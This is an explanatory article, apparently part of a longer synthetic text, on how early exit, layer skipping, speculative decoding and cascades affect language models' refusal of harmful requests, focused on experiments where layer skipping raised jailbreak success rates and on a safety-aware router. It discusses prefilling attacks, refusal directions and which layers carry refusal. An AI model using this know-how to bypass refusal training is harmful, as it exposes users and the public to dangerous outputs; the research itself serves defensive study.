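# How early exits, layer skipping, speculative decoding and model cascades affect AI safety

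## How language models save computation, and where refusal fits in

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it normally runs its entire network. Engineers call this running at full depth. It takes a lot of computation, which they have found several ways to reduce. The model can stop at an intermediate layer or skip some layers. A small model can draft text for the large one to check, or it can take requests first and pass on only those it handles badly.

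Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they train and test this behavior with all of the model's layers running. A shortcut that barely changes ordinary answers may still change whether the model refuses. Running only the early layers can also help detect harmful requests with little compute, because those layers already carry a good deal of information about what a user is asking for.

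### One request through a transformer

Suppose a user asks a chat model for instructions on breaking into a house. The model is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Software splits the request into tokens, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state and passes on the sum, which Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, write as

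$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The update first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then uses a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, to transform each token's state separately. After the last layer, an output head turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those probabilities.

Every layer takes in and outputs a vector of the same size, so software can skip a layer, or send an intermediate layer's output straight to the output head, and still get a token. The token may differ from the one the full network would have produced.

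Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel. At each layer it computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, which later tokens use through attention, and it stores them in the KV cache. In decoding, the model generates the answer token by token. For each new token, it reads all the stored keys and values and adds new ones. The cache can get large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, calculate about 320 KiB per token for a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama type, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while the speed of reading memory often limits decoding.

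The refusal begins with the first token of the answer, which the model chooses at the end of prefill from the last layer's output at the final position of the prompt. A trained chat model will probably open its answer to the house-breaking request with a stock phrase. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

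### Four ways of running less

**Early exit** takes the prediction from an intermediate layer and does not run the later ones. *BranchyNet* (2017) added exit branches to image classifiers so that they could classify easy images without running every layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to text generation, with the model exiting as soon as a confidence score reaches a threshold. One such score is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For example, in a 32-layer model with a threshold of 0.6, the top two tokens might have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 after layer 12. The gap is 0.15, so the model continues. After layer 20 the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70, so the model outputs the top token and does not run layers 21 to 32 for it.

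A token that exits early leaves the KV cache incomplete, since later tokens may need keys and values from layers it never reached. Schuster and colleagues copy the exit layer's hidden state to the skipped layers and compute the missing keys and values from it. They tested this on news summaries with an 8-layer model and an idealised exit rule, which always stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's. The model used 1.53 layers per token on average and scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 when it used all 8 layers.

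Their model had learned to predict from every layer, whereas ordinary models train their output heads only on the last layer's states. On one coding prompt, Elhoushi and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only 26% of the computation. The model also reversed some predictions in later layers. For one token, it predicted "range" at layer 7, changed its prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range".

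**Layer skipping** bypasses some layers but still runs later ones. *SkipNet* (2017) put small gating networks between the layers of an image classifier to decide which layers to run for each image. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to choose separately for each token, with a cap on how many tokens each layer may process.

A layer router determines whether each layer runs. *LayerRoute* (Sikdar, 2026) uses about the simplest router possible, which maps a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is above 0.5, the layer runs; otherwise, the hidden state passes through unchanged. For example, a weighted sum of 0.9 becomes 0.71 and the layer runs, while a sum of −0.4 becomes 0.40 and the model skips the layer. The router sets this once per layer for the whole input. In a 24-layer model, an average of 20.34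 layers ran for calls to software tools and 23.44 for planning problems.

In *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) added a router to an existing model without changing the model's weights. Their system, FlexiDepth, skips 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B while maintaining its benchmark scores. Skipping layers does not always save time. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) measured FlexiDepth and found that it ran 89% of its layers and took 1.94% longer per token than the same model with the router switched off.

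**Speculative decoding** pairs a large target model with a small draft model. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model checks them all in one pass. If the draft is "I cannot help you break", with each word counted as one token, the target might keep the first three, reject "you" and supply "with" instead. One run of the target has then produced four tokens, which would take four runs in ordinary decoding. The idea dates from 2022, when *Speculative Decoding* applied it to translation-style models and *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias) gave a version that works with existing models without retraining.

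If the target accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes γ tokens at a time, Leviathan and colleagues show that one target run yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5 that is 3.69. The saving is in time. The total arithmetic goes up, by a factor of 1.63 in this example even if the draft model costs nothing, because the target also processes drafts that it then throws away. The trade pays off because decoding so often waits on memory, and checking five tokens requires reading the model's weights only once. A draft head, a small module attached to the target model, can stand in for the separate draft model.

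**A cascade** runs a small, cheap model first and escalates the request to a larger, more expensive one if a confidence score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the user gets the small model's answer if it scores 0.9, but the request goes to the large model if it scores 0.55. The average cost per request is the small model's price plus the large model's price times the share of requests escalated. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought cascades to commercial language models and matched the best single model of the time at up to 98% lower cost. Confidence scores are an imperfect guide to which requests need escalating. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) reports that they escalate many questions that the later models also get wrong. A model router instead picks one model per request, usually before any model has answered. Cascades can also consist of classifiers and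 serve as safety monitors.

### Exact and approximate savings

For speculative decoding, Leviathan and colleagues use an acceptance rule that compares the two models' probabilities for each drafted token. The rule guarantees that the finished text has the same probability distribution as text from the target model alone, whatever the draft model proposes. The system is therefore as likely to refuse a harmful request as the target model would be on its own. Some systems relax the rule to keep more drafted tokens, and they lose this guarantee.

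Early exit and layer skipping are approximate, so their output can drift from the full model's. Elhoushi and colleagues make early exit exact by treating the early prediction as a draft and checking it with the remaining layers. Schuster and colleagues limit the drift by setting the exit threshold on a sample of prompts so that, with high probability, the early-exit text differs on average from the full model's text by no more than a chosen tolerance.

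The bound is weak for refusal because it only limits an average. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one request in a thousand is harmful. The shortened model could answer every harmful request completely differently from the full model, and the bound would still hold because this would add at most 0.001 to the average.

A cascade returns the smaller model's answer whenever that answer passes a threshold, and it is not designed to reproduce the large model's output. In those cases, whether the user gets a refusal depends on the smaller model's refusal training.

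### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples, among them refusals of harmful requests. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's own answers receive a reward that reflects human judgments. Direct preference optimization works from pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one, here the refusal, relative to the worse. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write the fine-tuning loss for a harmful prompt x with refusal r as

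$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{:t}),$$

averaged over the training examples. It penalises the model for each refusal token to which it gives a low probability.

Every probability in that sum comes from the output head after all the layers have run, and the same is true of the preference losses. Two networks with identical final probabilities therefore have identical losses, even if one would already refuse when stopped at layer 20 and the other would comply. Training does change the intermediate layers, because the error signal passes back through all of them, but it sets no target for what they should produce without the later layers. One therefore has to measure whether a model still refuses when some of its layers are not run.

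*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on where in the network refusal arises. It compares 18 models before and after such training. It applies the output head to the hidden state before and after each update to that state, then measures how far the update shifts the balance from complying words towards refusing ones, and how much larger that shift is for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The models could already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones before training, and training did not consistently improve this. However, the MLPs' push towards refusal grew in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median 23% of the positive part of that push before training and 64% after.

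If that is right, an early exit skips the layers that contribute most to refusal. However, the measurement has a weakness, because it reads intermediate states through an output head that was trained only on final ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also links refusal to MLP layers, but to those in the network's middle blocks.

Permanently removing layers gives a rough idea of how much skipping them could weaken refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) describes cutting layers out of small models from several families. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the cut, depending on the family, and 29% to 51% afterwards. These figures do not apply directly to the skipping methods above, which are less disruptive, and pruning also damages a model's other abilities.

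### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

Safety researchers also use "depth" to mean how far into an answer a token comes, rather than how many layers the model has. In 2024, Qi and colleagues called safety training shallow because it mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer. They compared chat models' token-by-token predictions on harmful answers with those of the base models they were trained from, and found that the differences were concentrated at the start.

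A few forced opening words were enough to make the base models look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%. When the researchers instead forced a safety-trained model to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening got longer. This is called a prefilling attack, though the name is unrelated to the prefill phase.

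Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for why training updates concentrate on an answer's opening tokens. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, even the base model continues it with high confidence, and a token that the model already predicts confidently produces almost no training signal. Their proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but they measured probabilities of around 0.5, so the argument holds in a weaker form.

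Later work mostly supports this finding. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, although newer training methods spread it further. *SAVeR²* (2026), for instance, reports a change that persists through the model's reasoning and final answer. In models that reason at length before answering, refusal still seems to be decided at the start of the visible answer. Weng and colleagues studied six such models and found that the push towards refusal was weak throughout the reasoning, then jumped just before the first token of the answer.

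So refusal can depend mostly on the network's last layers at the first few tokens of an answer. If it does, a shortcut's risk should depend on whether it affects that computation. Schuster and colleagues did not design their exit rule with refusal in mind, but it happens to be strictest at those first tokens when its threshold is set to start high and fall as the text goes on. They allow for this setting because early errors do more damage to a summary.

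### Probes, guard models and measures of safety

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. It usually takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful, the same arithmetic as in Sikdar's layer router. It needs only the layers up to the one it reads, and it adds almost no computation if the model is running anyway. A related method subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used this method to identify a direction in the hidden state that suppresses refusal when removed and induces it when added. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal.

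A guard model is a separate language model that developers train to classify prompts or answers as safe or harmful. Its input is text, so it works with any model, but running a second network takes extra computation.

The standard score for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Its value is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of a 32-layer model, and the one at layer 16 reached 0.946. AUROC measures only ranking, so whoever deploys the probe must still choose a threshold, which determines the balance between missed harmful requests and false alarms. A high score also does not mean that the model will refuse, since recognising harm and refusing depend on partly different computations.

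The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. When the requests are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusal training, it is usually called the attack success rate. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Li and Harris reported a harmful-response rate for full-depth Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 3.77% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 9.00% on a version with human-written jailbreaks. Its false-refusal rate was 4.40% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and 21.88% on the benign part of another benchmark, WildJailbreak.

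These rates depend on how the answers were judged. Li and Harris used WildGuard, an open guard model, while Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* matches refusal phrases, a method that agreed with a human labeller on 92% of 240 sampled answers and slightly under-counted refusals.

The refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts can each mislead when read alone. In the same work, an intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones. A version with layers removed and retrained without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and only 6% of benign ones.

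## Layer skipping that raised the rate of harmful answers

In October 2026, Li and Harris tested whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct still refuses harmful requests when it skips layers. They used WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised with jailbreak tactics. The full-depth model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the prompts. The rate was 41.67% with FlexiDepth and 31.25% with DiffSkip, a related method. Both methods leave the model's original weights unchanged.

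### How the methods skip

FlexiDepth adds a small router and a small adapter to each of the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. As in Sikdar's LayerRoute, the router turns the hidden state $x$ into a score $g$ between 0 and 1, but it does so separately for each token. A token that scores above a threshold $\tau$ goes through the layer's attention and MLP. Otherwise it goes through the adapter, a miniature MLP with a sixteenth of the usual inner width. Leaving out normalisation, the layer's output is

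$$x' = \begin{cases} h + g\,\mathrm{MLP}(h) & \text{if } g > \tau \\ x + (1-g)\,\mathrm{Adapter}(x) & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the attention update. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a token that scores 0.8 gets the attention update and 0.8 times the MLP update. A token that scores 0.3 gets no attention update and 0.7 times the adapter's output. The layer still computes keys and values for the tokens that skip it, which keeps the KV cache complete.

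Luo and colleagues trained only the routers and adapters, on a general instruction dataset called Tulu-v2. The training loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = L_{\text{lm}} + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{l} g_t^l\Big)^2.$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the training text. The second penalises the use of layers, and does so more steeply for tokens that already use many. Going from 8 routed layers to 9 adds 17 to the square, while going from 15 to 16 adds 31. The trained model used an average of 21.95 layers per token to copy a news paragraph and 30.27 to continue one. The loss does not compare the model's answers with those of the original model, and none of the six benchmarks Luo and colleagues reported tests refusal.

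*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), by the same three researchers, skips only MLPs, again in the second half of the network, and always runs attention. The researchers found that in most layers the change made by attention points in a similar direction to the change the MLP makes next. Their router therefore uses the attention change to estimate whether the MLP is worth running. With about 8 MLPs skipped per token, the model kept 91.3% of its average benchmark performance.

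Li and Harris also tested two methods that remove the same layers for every input. ShortGPT deletes the layers whose output differs least from their input, and LaCo merges several layers into an earlier one. Both left 24 of the 32 layers.

A fifth method, Router-Tuning, selects which components to skip for each input but has no adapters, so a skipped component adds nothing to the hidden state. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Router-Tuning*, trained only the routers, which took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. They could set the routers to skip whole layers, only attention or only MLPs. Skipping attention in Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered its average score over eight tasks only slightly, from 69.3 to 69.1, while skipping whole layers lowered it to 58.7. Li and Harris tested all three versions on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

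### Harmful answers, false refusals and broken text

The table gives Li and Harris's results in per cent. The first four columns are harmful-response rates. StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests, and GSM8K is a set of maths word problems used here to check general ability.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | StrongREJECT | XSTest false refusals | GSM8K accuracy |
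|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, full depth | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 0.32 | 4.40 | 70.36 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 1.60 | 12.00 | 65.66 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 2.24 | 12.00 | 63.28 |
| ShortGPT | 60.42 | 70.44 | 87.00 | 73.16 | 76.80 | 2.05 |
| LaCo | 41.67 | 20.75 | 62.94 | 25.88 | 46.40 | 2.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full depth | 52.08 | 4.40 | 38.25 | 1.92 | 4.00 | 70.74 |
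| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.92 | 81.13 | 63.94 | 69.01 | 1.60 | 72.02 |
| Router-Tuning, attention | 67.71 | 34.59 | 42.88 | 22.68 | 1.60 | 41.17 |
| Router-Tuning, MLP | 69.79 | 42.14 | 51.50 | 23.96 | 10.80 | 73.46 |

FlexiDepth raised the rate of harmful answers most on jailbreaks. It still refused nearly all the StrongREJECT requests, but on HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, its harmful-response rate rose from 9.00% to 55.44%. A developer who tested it only on plainly worded requests could easily have missed this increase.

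The WildJailbreak sample was probably only 96 prompts. Every percentage in that column corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 96, and Li and Harris give the same sample size for a related cost measurement. If so, the full-depth model gave 8 harmful answers, FlexiDepth 40 and DiffSkip 30, with rough 95% intervals of 4% to 16%, 32% to 52% and 23% to 41%. Both methods are clearly worse than full depth, but the sample is too small to show which of the two is safer. The human-jailbreak percentages fit a much larger sample of 1,600 prompts, which would give intervals of about 8% to 11% at full depth and 53% to 58% with FlexiDepth. The real uncertainty is greater if many of those prompts share a template or an underlying request, but it is unlikely to be large enough to close the gap.

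False refusals rose on one benchmark and fell on another. FlexiDepth refused 12.00% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 4.40% for the full model. On the benign part of WildJailbreak, it refused 5.47%, compared with 21.88% for the full model. The increase on XSTest suggests that skipping layers did not simply make the model more willing to answer everything.

FlexiDepth also did 78% more matrix arithmetic over whole answers to these prompts than the full-depth model, despite skipping layers, because its answers were longer. Refusals are short, and the full-depth model's answers to WildJailbreak averaged 123 tokens, compared with 358 for FlexiDepth.

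DiffSkip's figures need more caution, because 91.67% of its WildJailbreak answers fell into repetitive loops and the average answer was within two tokens of the 1,024-token limit. It also looped on 94.92% of the GSM8K problems while getting 63.28% of them right, which suggests that it often gives a proper answer and then fails to stop. A harmful answer is still harmful if repetition follows it, but developers would not deploy a model in this state without fixing it, and the fix might also change its refusals.

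ShortGPT and LaCo solved almost none of the maths problems. ShortGPT gave harmful answers to 73.16% of StrongREJECT requests and refused 76.80% of XSTest's harmless questions. One would expect such safety results from a model that can no longer interpret requests well, so they are weak evidence about refusal in particular.

With Router-Tuning, by contrast, the version that skips whole layers scored slightly above the original Qwen model on GSM8K and refused fewer harmless questions. But its harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 81.13%, against 4.40% for the original. The model had mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, even plainly worded ones, while keeping its other abilities.

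### Restoring the skipped layers

A layer-skipping model could give more harmful answers because it skips layers or because of some other effect of how it was built. To separate these causes for FlexiDepth, Li and Harris took the same trained model and forced it to run the layers it would otherwise have skipped, in prefill only, in decoding only, and in both phases. The table gives percentages.

| Layers restored | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest false refusals |
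|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| In prefill | 9.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| In decoding | 36.4 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| In both phases | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

When all the layers ran in both phases, the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak was about the same as the original model's 8.33%. This is the best evidence that the skipping path caused the rise. If training the routers and adapters had damaged refusal in some other way, the damage should have remained even with all the layers running.

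The unrestored and restored models appear to have been tested on different samples of WildJailbreak prompts, which would make the drop from 41.67% to 9.6% only approximate. The 41.67% in the first row is repeated from the 96-prompt comparison, but the three restored figures do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 96. They fit 24, 91 and 19 out of 250. The comparison among the restored versions is sounder, with rough intervals of 7% to 14% for prefill, 31% to 43% for decoding and 5% to 12% for both.

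Running the full network during prefill removed most of the harmful answers, while running it only during decoding removed few or none. This fits the way a refusal begins, with a first token that the model generates at the end of prefill. If the prompt was processed with layers skipped, running the full network afterwards cannot change that token, and later tokens still read the altered cache.

The false refusals show that the first token does not fully determine whether the model refuses. If the model always picks the most probable token, restoring prefill alone gives the same first token as restoring both phases. Yet the model refused 27.6% of XSTest's harmless questions with only prefill restored and 7.2% with both phases restored, so the difference must arise later in the answer. For example, an answer that opens with "I" can continue with "cannot" or "would be happy to help", and the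 model picks the continuation during decoding. Li and Harris do not explain why skipping layers during decoding would favour refusal after the full network has processed the prompt. One possibility is that the routers and adapters were trained on text that took the skipping path throughout, so they handle a cache from the full network badly.

With FlexiDepth as trained, running every layer for the prompt and skipping layers only while generating is not a workable fix. It would keep the harmful-response rate near the original, but the model would refuse more than a quarter of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions.

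The experiment also doesn't show whether the harm comes from the missing computation, from what the adapters learned on Tulu-v2, or from both. Running a skipped layer restores its attention and MLP, but also removes the adapter that had replaced them. The adapters have a large effect on performance. Luo and colleagues found that without them, FlexiDepth kept only 28.1% of the original benchmark performance. The fully restored model may also differ from the original, because FlexiDepth multiplies the MLP update of each layer it runs by the router's score. This may be why the restored model still refused 7.2% of XSTest questions, while the original refused 4.4%.

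### Restoring one layer at a time

To test whether some layers matter more than others, Li and Harris restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32, and left the learned skipping in place everywhere else. On this set of WildJailbreak prompts, FlexiDepth's harmful-response rate was 50.0% before any layer was restored. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 in prefill reduced it to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 left it at 50.0%. Each of these changes adds the same amount of computation, so the number of layers a model runs is a poor predictor of its safety.

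Layer 18 showed the same pattern. Restoring it only during decoding changed nothing, while restoring it during both prefill and decoding gave 21.9%, the same as restoring it only during prefill.

These percentages fit a sample of 32 prompts, with 16 harmful answers before any layer was restored and 7 after restoring layer 18 or 20. The rough confidence intervals, 34% to 66% and 11% to 39%, overlap. The comparison is somewhat stronger than the overlap suggests because every run used the same prompts, so at least nine must have changed from a harmful answer to a safe one. However, testing 16 layers in three settings makes 48 trials, and the largest drop among so many will partly reflect luck. Li and Harris also report that restoring some layers increased the harmful-response rate. With 32 prompts, one extra harmful answer raises the rate by three percentage points, so small increases mean little.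 The large difference between the results for layers 18 and 20 and those for layers 23 and 32 deserves a test on more prompts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but answers anyway. To tell these apart, Li and Harris used their layer-by-layer probes, which read the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The layer-16 probe had reached its AUROC of 0.946 on prompts held out from its training.

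FlexiDepth's routers begin at layer 17, so layers 1 to 16 always run and process the prompt exactly as they do in the original model. The layer-16 probe can therefore detect the same information in both models, and the extra harmful answers must come from what happens after that layer. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts (31%, with a rough interval of 25% to 38%) had a hidden state on the harmful side of the probe's boundary and still ended in a harmful answer.

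Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran for individual prompts. When a user asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused if layer 21 ran on the prompt and wrote the report if it skipped that layer. When a user asked for an exposé based on unverified online claims, the model refused if layer 20 ran and complied if it skipped that layer. The layer-16 probe rated both prompts as strongly harmful. Its reading must have been the same in both runs of each prompt, since layers 20 and 21 come after layer 16.

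Such reversals were rare. Among cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 combinations of prompt and layer and left the refusal in place in 170. Running one skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in only one combination. The examples show that a later layer can decide the outcome after the model has detected the harm. They do not suggest that most refusals depend on any one layer, and the large rise in harmful answers under FlexiDepth probably comes from skipping several layers together.

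In another test, Li and Harris used one prompt asking for a tutorial to help developers find and repair login vulnerabilities, and a second asking for a tutorial to help attackers exploit them. They copied the last token's internal state at layer 16 from the attackers' prompt into the run on the developers' prompt. The answer then began by stating that the model was "not capable of providing tutorials", but went on to outline how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. A random state of the same size did not produce this opening refusal. The copied state apparently carried a tendency to refuse but not the task. The test used one pair of prompts and produced only a partial refusal.

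The probe may detect alarming words or topics as well as harmful intent, and the rest of the network may not use the same information. Still, a monitor that reads layer 16 would get the same signal from FlexiDepth as from the full model, even for requests that FlexiDepth no longer refuses. Detectors such as EEG-Defender rely on early layers in this way. Li and Harris later trained a layer router to keep the computations needed for refusal.

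### How far the explanation extends

There is no equivalent of the restoration experiment for Router-Tuning, and other evidence suggests that skipped layers explain only part, perhaps a small part, of its results. Li and Harris do not say how they trained their versions. The standard method keeps the original weights fixed, but He and colleagues also describe a variant that combines the routers with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the network. This variant raised Llama-3-8B's average task score from 69.6 to 70.9, while routers alone left it almost unchanged.

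Several of Li and Harris's figures look more like results from the LoRA variant. The version that skips MLPs beat the original Qwen model on GSM8K and two common-sense benchmarks, whereas in He and colleagues' experiments, skipping MLPs without further training had lowered scores by about ten points on average. The amount of computation is stronger evidence. On WildJailbreak, this version's answers were as long as the original model's, at about 635 tokens, but it did 1.8% more matrix arithmetic. A model that skipped a substantial share of its MLPs would have done less.

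Fine-tuning can accidentally turn off most skipping. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* describes this in another method, SkipGPT, whose developers train the router first and add LoRA afterwards. The model ran 80.75% of its components with LoRA disabled and 97.44% with it enabled, because LoRA changed the hidden states that the fixed router takes as input. If something similar happened to the Qwen models, their harmful answers came mainly from fine-tuning. This would be unsurprising, since earlier studies cited in *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that even small fine-tuning updates can weaken refusal. Running the Qwen versions with every layer forced on would show whether fine-tuning was the main cause.

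Li and Harris also include two systems that adjust how much a model reasons before it answers. On StrongREJECT, ARM gave harmful answers to 89.8% of requests, compared with 38.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used as its reference. Plan-and-Budget gave harmful answers to 21.3%, compared with 1.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Again, no run restores the full reasoning budget while keeping everything else the same, so differences in training or prompting could account for some of these large increases. Neither system changes which layers the model runs, so the results don't bear directly on layer skipping.

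### Where refusal sits in the weights

If developers knew which layers refusals depend on, they could set a layer router never to skip them. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, published in August 2026, looked for those layers by copying selected weights from safety-trained models into models with the same architecture but no safety training. The largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the other model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8.

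The MLPs in the ninth to twelfth layers were the most effective single block, but on their own they produced only 13 refusals. A step-by-step search over blocks of four layers picked this block first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. Transferring the MLP weights also brought false refusals. The model that received all of them refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which were chosen because they were likely to trigger false refusals.

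The same paper describes earlier work that also found refusal to be concentrated in parts of the model. Zhao and colleagues (2024) used layer-by-layer pruning to identify a set of "safety layers". Wei and colleagues (2024) traced safety-critical behaviour to around 3% of a model's parameters and found that safety and general usefulness were easier to separate in MLPs than in attention.

FlexiDepth and DiffSkip never skip the ninth to twelfth layers, which at first seems to conflict with the rise in harmful answers. The results for the Llama-based pair in *Localizing Safety Alignment* make the rise even harder to explain. Copying the whole second half of the network produced at most 2 refusals out of 30 on any benchmark, while copying the first half produced up to 18.

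The two experiments measure different things, though. Copying weights shows where safety training left the changes that matter, in a network that then runs all its layers. Skipping layers shows which ones are needed to turn those changes into an answer. A middle layer could add a signal that favours refusal, and later layers could convert it into the words "I cannot" using abilities they had before safety training. The model receiving the copied weights would already have such later layers, so copying them would add little, but skipping them could still prevent the refusal. This account also fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that the last quarter of the layers pushes the output most strongly towards refusal words. Nobody has tested it by copying weights and skipping layers in the same model.

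A fixed list of protected layers might still not be enough, because a layer's effect on refusal depends on which other layers are present, and a layer router changes that combination from token to token. In the 100-prompt test, copying six of the seven MLP blocks produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. With the Llama-based pair on one benchmark, adding a seventh block cut refusals from 8 to 4 out of 30. These counts are small, but refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches.

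## SafeDepth: training the layer router on safety

FlexiDepth's training rewarded accurate text prediction and low layer use, neither of which required the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Li and Harris built SafeDepth to add that requirement. During training, they checked whether whole answers were safe, traced the results back to individual routing decisions, and trained the layer router on the decisions that made answers safe. On human-written jailbreaks, SafeDepth gave harmful answers to 25.25% of requests, compared with 55.44% for FlexiDepth and 9.00% for the full-depth model.

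### The skip path

SafeDepth keeps all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct frozen and adds adapters and a router. It can skip any of the 32 layers, whereas FlexiDepth always runs the first 16. As in FlexiDepth, a layer still computes the key and value of a token that skips it, which takes only about 4% of the layer's weights. The token bypasses the rest of the layer and goes through an adapter, which turns the incoming hidden state $h$ into

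$$\tilde{h} = h + W^{\text{up}}\,\sigma\big(W^{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\big).$$

Here LN normalises the vector, $W^{\text{down}}$ compresses it into a shorter one, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W^{\text{up}}$ expands the result to the original size.

Luo and colleagues trained FlexiDepth's adapters and routers together from the start. Li and Harris first train each adapter on its own to imitate the layer it will replace. They run the full layer, take its output $h^{\text{full}}$ as the target, and minimise

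$$L_{\text{adapt}} = \lVert \tilde{h} - h^{\text{full}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\cos}\big[1 - \cos(\tilde{h}, h^{\text{full}})\big].$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises any difference in direction. For example, if the target were (3, 4) and the adapter produced (6, 8), the second term would be zero because the direction is right, but the first would be 25.

### Phase I: quality and cost

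A single router serves all the layers. Its inputs are the token's hidden state, the layer's number and the inference phase, and it produces two scores, one for running the layer and one for skipping it:

$$s = W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + e_{\text{layer}} + e_{\text{phase}}\big) + b.$$

The vectors $e_{\text{layer}}$ and $e_{\text{phase}}$ are learned. $e_{\text{phase}}$ lets the router treat prefill and decoding differently, which matters because FlexiDepth's harmful answers came mostly from skipping during prefill. The router picks the option with the higher score. For example, scores of 1.2 for running and 0.4 for skipping give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, so the layer runs.

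This yes-or-no choice is awkward to train because a small change in a score usually doesn't change the choice or the output. Li and Harris use a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator. The model still makes a yes-or-no choice when it computes its output, but the training software calculates the updates as if the output were a blend of the two paths, weighted by their probabilities.

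Phase I trains the router and adapters together on Tulu-v2, as in FlexiDepth, with the loss

$$L_{\text{I}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{comp}} L_{\text{comp}}.$$

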